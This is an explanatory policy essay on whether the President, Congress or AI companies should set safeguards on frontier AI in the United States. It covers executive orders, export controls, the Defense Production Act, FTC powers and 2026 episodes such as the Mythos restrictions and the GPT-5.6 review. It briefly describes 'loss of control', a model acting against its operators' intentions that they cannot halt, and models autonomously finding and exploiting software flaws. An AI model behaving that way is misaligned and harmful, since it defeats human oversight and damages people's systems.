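# Who should set the safeguards on frontier AI: the President, Congress or the companies

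## What it means to set a safeguard, and who in the United States can do it

No single body in the United States decides what requirements a frontier AI model must meet before a company builds, uses or releases it. Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A safeguard is a requirement that limits how a developer builds, tests, secures, uses or releases a model, to prevent serious harm. Two Presidents, several state legislatures and the companies have set some safeguards since 2023. Congress has debated bills on frontier AI but has not passed one, and by late 2026 there was open dispute over who should have the final say.

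Because the frontier keeps moving, it is hard to define in a legal text which models count. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records safety promises that leading developers made to the Biden administration in July 2023. The promises applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* identifies this explicit focus on frontier models as a notable feature. State legislators preferred a numerical threshold. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations by developers with revenue of at least $500 million a year, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine state, European and industry schemes and was published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

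A numerical threshold is easy to apply but can easily become outdated. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above that threshold, CSIS noted. The list did not include Mythos, the Anthropic model that had alarmed Washington a month earlier, perhaps because outsiders lacked the figures to estimate how much computing power its training used. President Trump took a different approach in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. Under the order, a classified test of cyber capability determines whether a model counts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

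Most American proposals address the same three risks:

- Cyberattack: a model finds flaws in software and exploits them, for a user or on its own.
- Biological or chemical weapons: a model supplies the expertise that a would-be attacker lacks. Bills usually group these with nuclear and radiological weapons.
- Loss of control: a model acts against the intentions of the people running it, and they cannot correct or halt it.

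All the state bills that CSIS compared cover weapons and cyberattack, and most also cover loss of control. They apply only to catastrophes, generally defined as more than 50 or 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

In March 2026 *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called these dangers consequential "even if still hypothetical". For cyberattacks, that description was out of date within weeks. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April because the model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human direction. By September OpenAI was facing a class action over a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach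 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs argue the autonomous nature of the incident is not a sufficient defence.

### Writing, checking and stopping

Setting a safeguard is better understood as three jobs, though the debate often treats it as one. The jobs are writing the standard, checking whether a developer meets it, and ordering a stop when the developer does not.

Suppose a company called Halden has trained a model called Kestrel and plans to release it. Somebody has written a standard that bars developers from releasing a model that can break into a power company's network unaided until tests show that it refuses requests to do so. Somebody has to run those tests on Kestrel, with enough access to learn whether a determined user can get around its refusals. If Kestrel fails and Halden wants to release it anyway, somebody needs the power to forbid the release and to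 punish Halden if it defies the order.

One federal agency could do all of this, or the work could be divided. An association of AI companies could write the standard, a private auditor paid by Halden could run the tests, and a federal judge could forbid the release at the Justice Department's request. Or Congress could write the standard, a government laboratory could run the tests, and a licensing office could decide whether to stop the release. Each arrangement has different weaknesses. An auditor who reports only to Halden's board can find a serious fault and have the board ignore it. If an official can stop a release but has no written standard to apply, he can halt Kestrel the night before launch without Halden ever having known what tests the model had to pass.

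American practice in 2026 already divides the work this way, though untidily. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (later CAISSI), has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. The state laws require a developer to adopt and publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which model capabilities trigger which protections, but they leave the developer to write most of the standard. Illinois also requires an outside evaluation, while California requires a developer only to disclose whether it used one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan their own standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

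The labels "self-regulation" and "government control" are therefore imprecise. A person can want companies to write the rules and also want a public official to have the power to stop a release.

### The instruments

Five kinds of instrument can carry a safeguard, and they differ in their legal force:

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can undo it | Can a court review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
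| Statute | Congress and the President, or Congress alone over a veto; in a state, its own legislature and governor | Everyone within its terms, private firms included | A later legislature; a court, if it is unconstitutional; for state law, also Congress through preemption | Yes |
| Agency rule | An agency to which Congress has delegated the power | Everyone within its terms, as a statute does | The agency, by a new rule; Congress; a court | Yes |
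| Executive order | The President | Federal agencies; private firms only where a statute or the Constitution gives the power | The same or a later President; Congress, if the power came from Congress; a court | Yes, usually through a suit against the officials who carry it out |
| Enforcement action | A prosecutor or an agency | The party it names | The agency, by dropping or settling the case; a court | Yes, and often a judge decides the case in the first place |
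| Voluntary commitment | Companies, sometimes together with the White House | Its signers, in honour only | Any signer | Rarely, unless a contract or statute gives the promise legal effect |

A federal statute is the hardest of these to make and to remove. Courts have reviewed the constitutionality of acts of Congress since the early republic, and the Federal Judicial Center's *Judicial Review of Executive Orders* traces the courts' power to review executive action to the same line of cases, beginning with *Marbury v. Madison* in 1803. Congress can also preempt a state statute by passing a federal law on the same matter.

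Congress can also leave the detail to an agency. The agency publishes a proposal, typically takes public comments for at least 30 days, responds to them and issues a final rule, which normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication. A valid rule has the force of a statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, an agency may skip the comment stage when delay would harm the public interest, or when the subject is a military or foreign affairs function. Both exceptions could matter for AI. The President also has a role in rulemaking, because a White House office reviews significant rules before publication. But Congress has given no agency a rulemaking power written for frontier AI models, and in its legislative proposals of March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create a new body with such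 a power.

An executive order is a President's written instruction to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a legal guide for members of Congress, explains that an order has legal effect only if the President draws on Article II of the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated. In *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills. Courts still use the scheme that Justice Robert Jackson set out in that case, in which a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act goes against what Congress has decided. A company that objects to an order cannot sue the President under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs agency procedure, but it can sue the agency that applies the order.

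In AI the main example is President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Most of it directed federal agencies, but one part, section 4.2, imposed testing and reporting requirements on private developers. As the Mercatus Center pointed out, Biden based those requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the President powers over industry for national defence. The order therefore bound companies only through a law Congress had passed decades earlier.

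Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and formally notified the Speaker of the House in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). By his count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, he revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda with the same signature. He did not need a vote in Congress or a period of public comment. The order's computing threshold survived in state bills, because legislators had already borrowed it.

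Enforcement works on one party at a time. Prosecutors or agency lawyers seek a fine, an injunction or a conviction under an existing law, usually one not written for AI. In Executive Order 14409, Trump told the Justice Department to prioritize AI-assisted crime under the existing statutes on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. Such laws can punish a person who misuses a model, but they don't require a model to pass a test before release. Trump has also spoken of catching misuse through the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

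Voluntary commitments depend on the signer's continued goodwill. The companies that made the 2023 promises said they meant to keep them until regulation on the same issues took effect. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of September 2026 also depends on goodwill. Trump, who published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (the name used in *AISN #83*; Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), called it "morally binding", and nobody announced a means of enforcing it.

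A document's form does not determine whether it binds anyone. Executive Order 14409, though issued by the President, creates only a "voluntary framework" for developers, according to its text in the Federal Register. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) therefore classified it as soft law, along with company codes of conduct.

Soft law sometimes becomes binding. Liu's main example is the cybersecurity framework that NIST, the federal standards institute, published as voluntary guidance in 2014. In 2017 President Trump made it compulsory for federal agencies, with their technology budgets at stake. Several states, including Ohio and Utah, later gave companies that follow recognised standards such as this one a defence against lawsuits over data breaches. The framework remains voluntary for most private firms. President Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of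 Rights, by contrast, never became law. He promised to work with Congress on it when he announced it in 2012, but nobody sponsored the 2015 draft. Liu attributes the difference to the government's leverage over its own agencies and contractors, which it lacked over consumer internet companies. That explanation is reasonable, but two cases are limited evidence for it.

### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

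CSIS and the Congressional Research Service record the events up to June 2026. Fortune (2026), Duball, and *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) cover July to September.

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes it.
- September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act; Trump orders a task force to challenge state AI laws.
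- April 2026: Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary government review before release.
- 12 June 2026: An export directive bars non-US citizens from Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable.
- 28 July 2026: More than 1,200 AI company employees ask Washington to help build the means to slow development.
- September 2026: Developers, with Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei the most vocal, call for a slower pace.
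- 29 September 2026: Trump and six companies sign the Joint Commitment.
- 3 November 2026: Americans vote in the midterm elections for the Congress that convenes in January 2027.

### The three positions

Some would leave safeguards to the President because they think existing executive and enforcement powers are enough. Scribner (2026) reported the bluntest version of this view in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. Others want an act of Congress, because a statute can bind every developer and stays in force when a President leaves office or a company changes its mind. Others want the companies to set their own rules, with or without outside auditors. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the September accord as a step towards a self-regulatory standard but warned that it left other questions of frontier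 AI governance unanswered.

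## The case for leaving it to the President

Alexander Hamilton made the general case for giving urgent decisions to one person in Federalist No. 70, a 1788 essay urging Americans to ratify the Constitution. He wrote that one person acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" than a group. He also thought a single executive was easier to hold responsible, because members of a council can blame one another.

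Each of Hamilton's points applies to AI. A President can call a chief executive the day his officials discover a danger, while a bill has to pass two chambers. He sees classified intelligence that no company sees, including what American agencies know about foreign hackers and Chinese laboratories. He is responsible for both national security and the economy, so he has reason to weigh the risk of releasing a model against the risk of falling behind China. And voters can remove a President but not a company's board.

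The point about intelligence mattered most in practice in 2026. According to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the United States, is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models by attacking them. The NSA works under the President. In October Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

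Hamilton's essay supports only part of this position. He argued against splitting the executive among several people, and in the same essay he described a legislature as better suited to deliberation. His reasoning fits stopping a dangerous release at short notice much better than it fits writing the standard. The electoral check is also weaker in a second term, because the Constitution bars Trump from being elected again and voters can punish only his party.

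### Trump's posts of 14 September 2026

Trump gave his own version of the argument in social media posts on 14 September. The week before, two Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could lead to human extinction, and Dario Amodei had published his call for slower development, which Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI had endorsed. Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added, as quoted in KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" He said his administration had already stopped Amodei from doing bad or potentially bad things.

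He also said that a "SICK conspiracy" was under way against AI and data centres, and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". In another post he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. In a phone call that day, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips AI developers use, agreed with him that there was too much alarm.

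These claims are hard to reconcile. If the danger is a hoax, a strong President has nothing to guard against and had no reason to stop Anthropic. The case for presidential control is better without the hoax claim, which also fits poorly with the administration's own conduct since the spring. Officials had already built a classified test for dangerous models and asked OpenAI to hold one back.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

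The test comes from the order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, more than sixteen months after he revoked Biden's, and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the order is about defending government and private computer systems, but Section 3 deals with frontier models. That section gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

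Officials set a threshold on this test of cyber skill, and a model that crosses it counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes that determination but must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA, along with other Pentagon officials where appropriate. Developers see the assessments only "as appropriate". Biological weapons and loss of control play no part in the designation, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

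Suppose again that Halden is developing Kestrel. Under the framework, it can go through these steps:

1. Halden asks the government whether Kestrel is a covered frontier model. It can do this while the model is still in development.
2. If the answer is yes, Halden gives the government access to Kestrel for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its confidential information and intellectual property.
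3. Halden and the government together select "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model early.

The early access is meant to help defenders. A bank or power company that can search its own software with Kestrel has a chance to fix the flaws before attackers get a similarly powerful tool. In the same order, Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such tools, including covered models where appropriate.

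The order's 30 days run up to a model's release to "other trusted partners", though press accounts often describe them as a review before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so Halden could wait much longer than 30 days before selling Kestrel to the public.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is the strongest textual evidence that the scheme is voluntary, but the disclaimer applies only to that section, and the order's general provisions leave untouched whatever authority agencies have under other laws. The general provisions also deny everyone a right to enforce the order against the government. If Halden believed that officials were running a licensing scheme in defiance of the disclaimer, it would have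 to sue under some other law.

A supporter of presidential control can argue that this design lets officials change the threshold as models improve, without a new law or another round of public comment. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass it, and for adversaries to learn which abilities worry the NSA. The cooperation also builds on the Commerce Department's voluntary testing agreements, which began with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and spread to three more developers in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, pointed out that sharing models in this way needs no new legislation, but warned that a regulatory choke point would become a political tool for later administrations.

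### The framework nobody has published

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline, but would not say what was in it. The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the benchmark and the threshold are classified but the framework is not. An official said that its unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft.

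The next day White House staff went through the finished text with companies. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that there was no plan to publish it and that only participating firms would get the details. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those firms. Leaks to the press suggest the framework left out many of the core concerns about AI safety, which would fit an order whose test covers only cyber capability.

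By September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the White House had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. A small developer can't prepare for a review whose rules only its larger competitors have read. On 13 October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know about the framework, including which models it covers. It was still unpublished in early December.

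Security is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold the framework, which officials chose not to classify. A public document could reveal nothing about the test and still explain how long a review lasts, who signs the decision and how a company can contest it.

### How it worked for GPT-5.6

The best-documented use of the process came before the framework existed. On 26 June 2026, 24 days after Trump signed the order, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. Before announcing it, the company had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities. At the government's request, it then gave the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. The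 Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* collects these statements.

The accounts differ on how much the government controlled. OpenAI described partners whose participation it had "shared with the government". *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical risk firm Stratfor, described entities that the government had vetted, and said OpenAI had acted under pressure.

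For those who favour presidential control, this is a fairly good result. The government got the delay it asked for without a court case or a new agency rule, and the company had its clearance about twelve days later. But the lack of a rule is also the main complaint. The government did not publish its reason for holding the model back or explain what had changed by 8 July, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay prevented any harm.

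### The cryptography request

A less visible request became public in December. Over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption, which protects bank transfers, private messages and much else online. The administration asked them to pause the work, VandeHei reported. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the results.

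The request was made well before it became public. A Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed sources who said all three companies had paused. One of them said Anthropic had been on hold since October. Google's research nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) did not mention a pause. They said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies restricted access to the findings and promised stronger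 safeguards against the use of their models to develop new attacks. They also endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That is an odd view to endorse during a pause, and it suggests that the companies cooperated without being fully persuaded.

The NSA asked, and the companies at least partly complied. Neither Reuters nor Axios reported that the agency had invoked a statute. It has since sent the companies proposed rules that go further. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and the NSA would see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA intends these as formal requirements, or who would enforce them.

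This episode may be the best evidence for the presidential position. The findings stayed secret for months while officials prepared a public warning, which the NSA issued on 2 December with guidance on replacing vulnerable encryption. Attackers could have learned where to look from an open debate in Congress about the same findings. Altman, whose company bore some of the cost, said the government "correctly has decided they get to make" the decision about who sees such work and when. But he called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government's interest in it is so strong, so his support doesn't automatically extend to the release of ordinary models.

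### Whether regulation helps China

A version of Trump's claim about China is worth taking seriously. Some estimates put Chinese models only about 90 days behind American ones, according to Geo News. If that is right, a licensing process that took three months per model could use up the whole lead. A President can delay a model's release for twelve days and then allow it, whereas a waiting period set by law would apply even when intelligence showed that a rival was about to take the lead.

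A delay ordered by the President does as much harm as one ordered by anyone else. Stratfor argued in June that the administration's own limits on releases and exports threatened to slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. One of the Reuters sources made a similar complaint about cryptography, where the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters he expected the NSA's effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

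So the China argument favours light or flexible safeguards, but it favours the President over Congress only if his decisions would be wiser than a rule Congress wrote. Not everyone in the race accepts the argument. Altman wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He wanted the government to help with international coordination, which falls largely to the President.

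### Licensing in practice, or free choice

Critics on the left and the right say that the voluntary process has become de facto licensing, a system in which firms wait for government approval although no law requires it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in August that the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public may have it, as a licensing office would. It said that several steps created this system, and that the decisive one was the export directive against Anthropic's models on 12 June, which showed every other developer what might happen to it. Trump had signed an order disclaiming any licence requirement ten days earlier.

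The think tank worries mainly about abuse. A President could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, or hold back one company's model while a competitor his family had invested in went ahead with its own. The think tank offers no evidence that either has happened. It also accepts that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do this, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

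The libertarian Cato Institute, which dislikes licensing in any form, describes the process in much the same way. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, called it "a licensing system in disguise" and judged it worse in some ways than an open licensing system. He compared it with the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. A regulator of that type has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, give public reasons and allow appeals, within limits set by Congress. He wrote that nobody knew what had made Fable and GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

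VandeHei's December report strengthens the charge. He wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows their release, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", though he named none. Yet he called the government's handling of the encryption findings "smart, proactive thinking", so a person can accept this description of the practice and still approve of it.

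Defenders of the order reply that firms can still decline, since it is voluntary on its face and carries no penalty. Just Security, a law and policy journal, observed that the order cites no statute that could support a compulsory permit, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose one without that authority. On this view, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 because it judged that good relations with the government were worth a twelve-day wait. Companies often make such judgements about regulators, and making one doesn't mean that the government's request was compulsory.

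This reply is correct about the order, but a company deciding whether to refuse will consider everything the government could do to it. Neither side has identified a developer that refused a request, released its model and suffered no consequences, which would be good evidence for the reply. The critics' evidence is also less clear than they suggest. Londoño inferred from the Anthropic case that companies which refuse the tests will probably face retaliation. But by his own account, Anthropic said it had tested Fable with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. If so, taking part may not protect other developers either. Their freedom to refuse therefore depends on the legal powers behind the requests.

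## Whether existing executive and enforcement powers are enough

Federal officials can already investigate, fine and prosecute an AI company and restrict its exports. To that extent Trump was right about "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power". But nearly all of it comes from statutes that Congress wrote for weapons, factories, foreign enemies, dishonest sellers or hackers. Prosecutors might be able to punish Halden after Kestrel had wrecked a power company's network, but it is much less clear that any official could test Kestrel beforehand and forbid its release.

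Two legal analyses cover most of this question. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) wrote the longer one, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, while Biden's Executive Order 14110 was in force. It ranks the available powers by how useful they would be for tracking and licensing AI chips, the creation of frontier models and their release. The Defense Production Act comes first, followed by export controls, emergency powers, conditions on federal money and the Federal Trade Commission. The laws on biological and chemical weapons are near the bottom. LawAI's short answer is "no" on whether all of these powers together could produce a complete licensing system.

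*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) examined a narrower question in May 2026, when the White House was considering a review system for new models: whether a President could force developers to take part. It considered the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act, and concluded that none was a sound basis for compulsory vetting. It did not discuss export controls, which the administration used against Anthropic less than six weeks later.

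### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the President control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system and keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that need a licence for some or all destinations. The list can include software and data. "Export" includes showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States. If BIS listed Kestrel's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, Halden might need a licence before a French engineer in its California office could work with them.

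Other export rules depend on what the buyer will do. An exporter needs a licence for any item if it knows or has reason to suspect that the item will help to make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Americans also need a licence to "support" such work abroad, and the regulations define support so broadly that almost any useful service counts.

BIS can act on these rules very quickly. It can require a licence for a named export by sending one company an is-informed letter, which takes effect without public comment. Nvidia received one on 26 August 2022 about sales of certain chips to China and Russia. After a broader rule that October, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions to China. A year later, BIS restricted those too and waived the usual 30-day wait. The 2018 act also exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including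 its provisions on court review, so a company challenging a letter has to argue that BIS violated the Constitution or went outside the statute altogether.

The government had used this power mostly on chips. In January 2025 a Biden administration rule added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the list, but Trump's Commerce Department dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models was a much more direct use of the power.

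As a source of safeguards, export law has two large gaps in coverage. It restricts only foreigners' access, so Halden could still sell Kestrel to any American, though a company that cannot tell its users' nationality might have to shut out everyone. Software that a developer has published without restriction is generally outside the regulations, so BIS has little power over open models. The regulations also contain no test of whether a model is safe, so an official can stop a transaction, but Halden has no published standard to try to meet.

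### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could get what it needed from private industry. Three of its original seven titles are still in effect. The act's definition of "national defense" has expanded over the decades to cover many kinds of civil emergency.

The most important provision for AI is section 705 of Title VII, which lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Biden's order relied on it to make developers report on their training runs, the security of their weights and their red-teaming results, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. The Commerce Department was requiring such reports by late January 2024. LawAI found this use unusual because the department had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of defence industries, and had last surveyed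 the AI sector in 1994. Even so, LawAI called the main public arguments against Biden's reporting rule "legally dubious".

Ball and Frazier read the provision more narrowly. They see Title VII as a set of tools for administering the rest of the act, and its information power as mainly a way to find weak points in supply chains. They wrote that compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly into any part of the statute.

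The two readings conflict less than they seem to. A report on how Kestrel performed in a test is information in the ordinary sense. Requiring its developer to give the NSA a working copy to attack goes much further, and a court could accept the reporting rule but reject that requirement. On either reading, section 705 does not let officials forbid a release.

Title I is stronger because it lets the President make companies put government contracts ahead of other work, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. In theory, officials could reserve scarce AI chips for developers that meet safety requirements, or order a developer that falls short to do other work first. LawAI raised both possibilities but called this approach "unprecedentedly aggressive". No President has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials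 used the contract power to speed up production of masks and ventilators, whereas using it to enforce AI safeguards could mean holding a product back.

Under Title III, the government can offer subsidies, loans and purchase commitments. In April 2020 the Pentagon used this power to award $133 million for N95 masks. The government could attach safety conditions to similar awards for AI, but a developer with plenty of private capital could turn down the money.

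Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a less noticed provision, lets the President approve voluntary agreements among competitors and gives them a defence against antitrust suits for what they do under those agreements. LawAI suggested that developers could use it to agree on shared safety standards, or on how fast to increase the size of training runs. This would remove a legal obstacle to cooperation, but it would not bind a company that stayed out.

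The act also needs periodic renewal, so a safeguard based on it depends on Congress more than it appears to. The 2019 renewal ran to September 2025, but Ball and Frazier still treated the act as available in May 2026.

### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 allows the President to "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, once he has declared a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. By LawAI's figures, IEEPA was the only or main statute behind 65 of 71 emergencies declared since 1976.

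Biden's order used IEEPA to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring them also to report foreign transactions that could result in someone training an advanced model with potential for cyberattacks. LawAI thought a President might go further and require an American developer to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. But the statute exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether this covers a model's weights.

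Ball and Frazier dismissed IEEPA in one sentence, as a law that officials would have to stretch. That seems right for the review system they had in mind. If Halden sells Kestrel to a bank in Ohio, the sale has no obvious foreign party for the President to regulate.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close or take control of certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation during a war or national emergency. It covers devices that emit between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and are suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Congress was thinking of radio beacons that might guide enemy aircraft. A lawyer could argue that the definition now includes most computers and therefore data centres. LawAI judged the provision unlikely to be used on AI and noted that no President has ever used it.

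### Conditions on federal contracts

The government can also refuse to buy from a developer that does not meet its terms. The Procurement Act lets the President set purchasing policy, and courts generally ask whether an order has a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient buying. LawAI expected a safety clause in AI contracts to pass that test. Such a clause could require audits, or bar a contractor from releasing any sufficiently advanced model before a government review.

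That forecast may be too confident. When Biden required federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19, several appeals courts ruled that he had probably exceeded his authority under the same act. A contract clause about the security of the model an agency is buying is easier to defend than one about the seller's other products.

A developer can escape a condition on a government contract by giving up the contract. The government could respond by forbidding its contractors to do business with developers that refuse the terms, and losing all of those customers would hurt a developer. The 2026 supply-chain designation of Anthropic used government purchasing in a similar way. Grants are harder for a President to use, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to set conditions on federal spending.

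### Consumer protection

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. It is deceptive if a claim or omission would mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. Unlike emergency powers, section 5 applies to purely domestic business. The FTC can act on likely harm before it happens, and can sometimes pursue a company that gave others the means to deceive.

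The FTC used its existing authority to police data security rather than wait for a new statute, suing companies on the theory that careless handling of customers' data was an unfair practice. Most of the cases ended in settlements that required specified security measures and outside audits. In several cases, companies had to delete models built on illegally collected data. LawAI thought the FTC could approach AI safety the same way, by treating the commercial release of a carelessly developed model as unfair and negotiating safeguards in a settlement.

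This is probably the best existing route to a lasting domestic safeguard, but it is slow and piecemeal. A settlement binds one company, and the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. Biological weapons and loss of control are very different from the misleading advertisements and lost customer data that the agency usually handles. LawAI quoted the view that section 5 would be an "awkward tool" for such risks. The FTC's earlier AI cases were modest. For example, in August 2023 it accused the company Automators of exaggerating what its AI tools could do.

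### Criminal law

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Other clauses cover fraud and damage. Trump's Executive Order 14409 gives priority to AI-assisted crime. That priority extends to people who use AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps with little human direction) to take data for criminal purposes, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

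The CFAA plainly applies to a criminal who uses Kestrel to rob a bank. It is much harder to apply to Halden, which sold a general-purpose product and did not know about the robbery. The weapons statutes have the same limit, since they make it a crime to knowingly develop, acquire or possess a biological or chemical weapon, or to knowingly help others do so in the ways they describe. A developer probably would not be at risk under them for releasing a model with weak refusals, but it might be if it ignored evidence of a particular customer's plans.

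Even without a licensing office, criminal law may still deter users with the threat of a long sentence and reckless executives with the threat of indictment. But prosecutors need a crime or an attempted crime to charge, and a conviction after a disaster such as an engineered pandemic would be of little use.

### What the courts would allow

A President who wanted to go beyond these statutes would run into *Youngstown*, the steel-mill case. Truman had seized the mills to prevent a strike. He relied on no specific statute, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power of seizure for labour disputes. Each of the three categories in Justice Jackson's opinion has a likely counterpart in AI:

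- Congress has authorised the act. An export licence for a listed model belongs here, and a court would be slow to overturn it.
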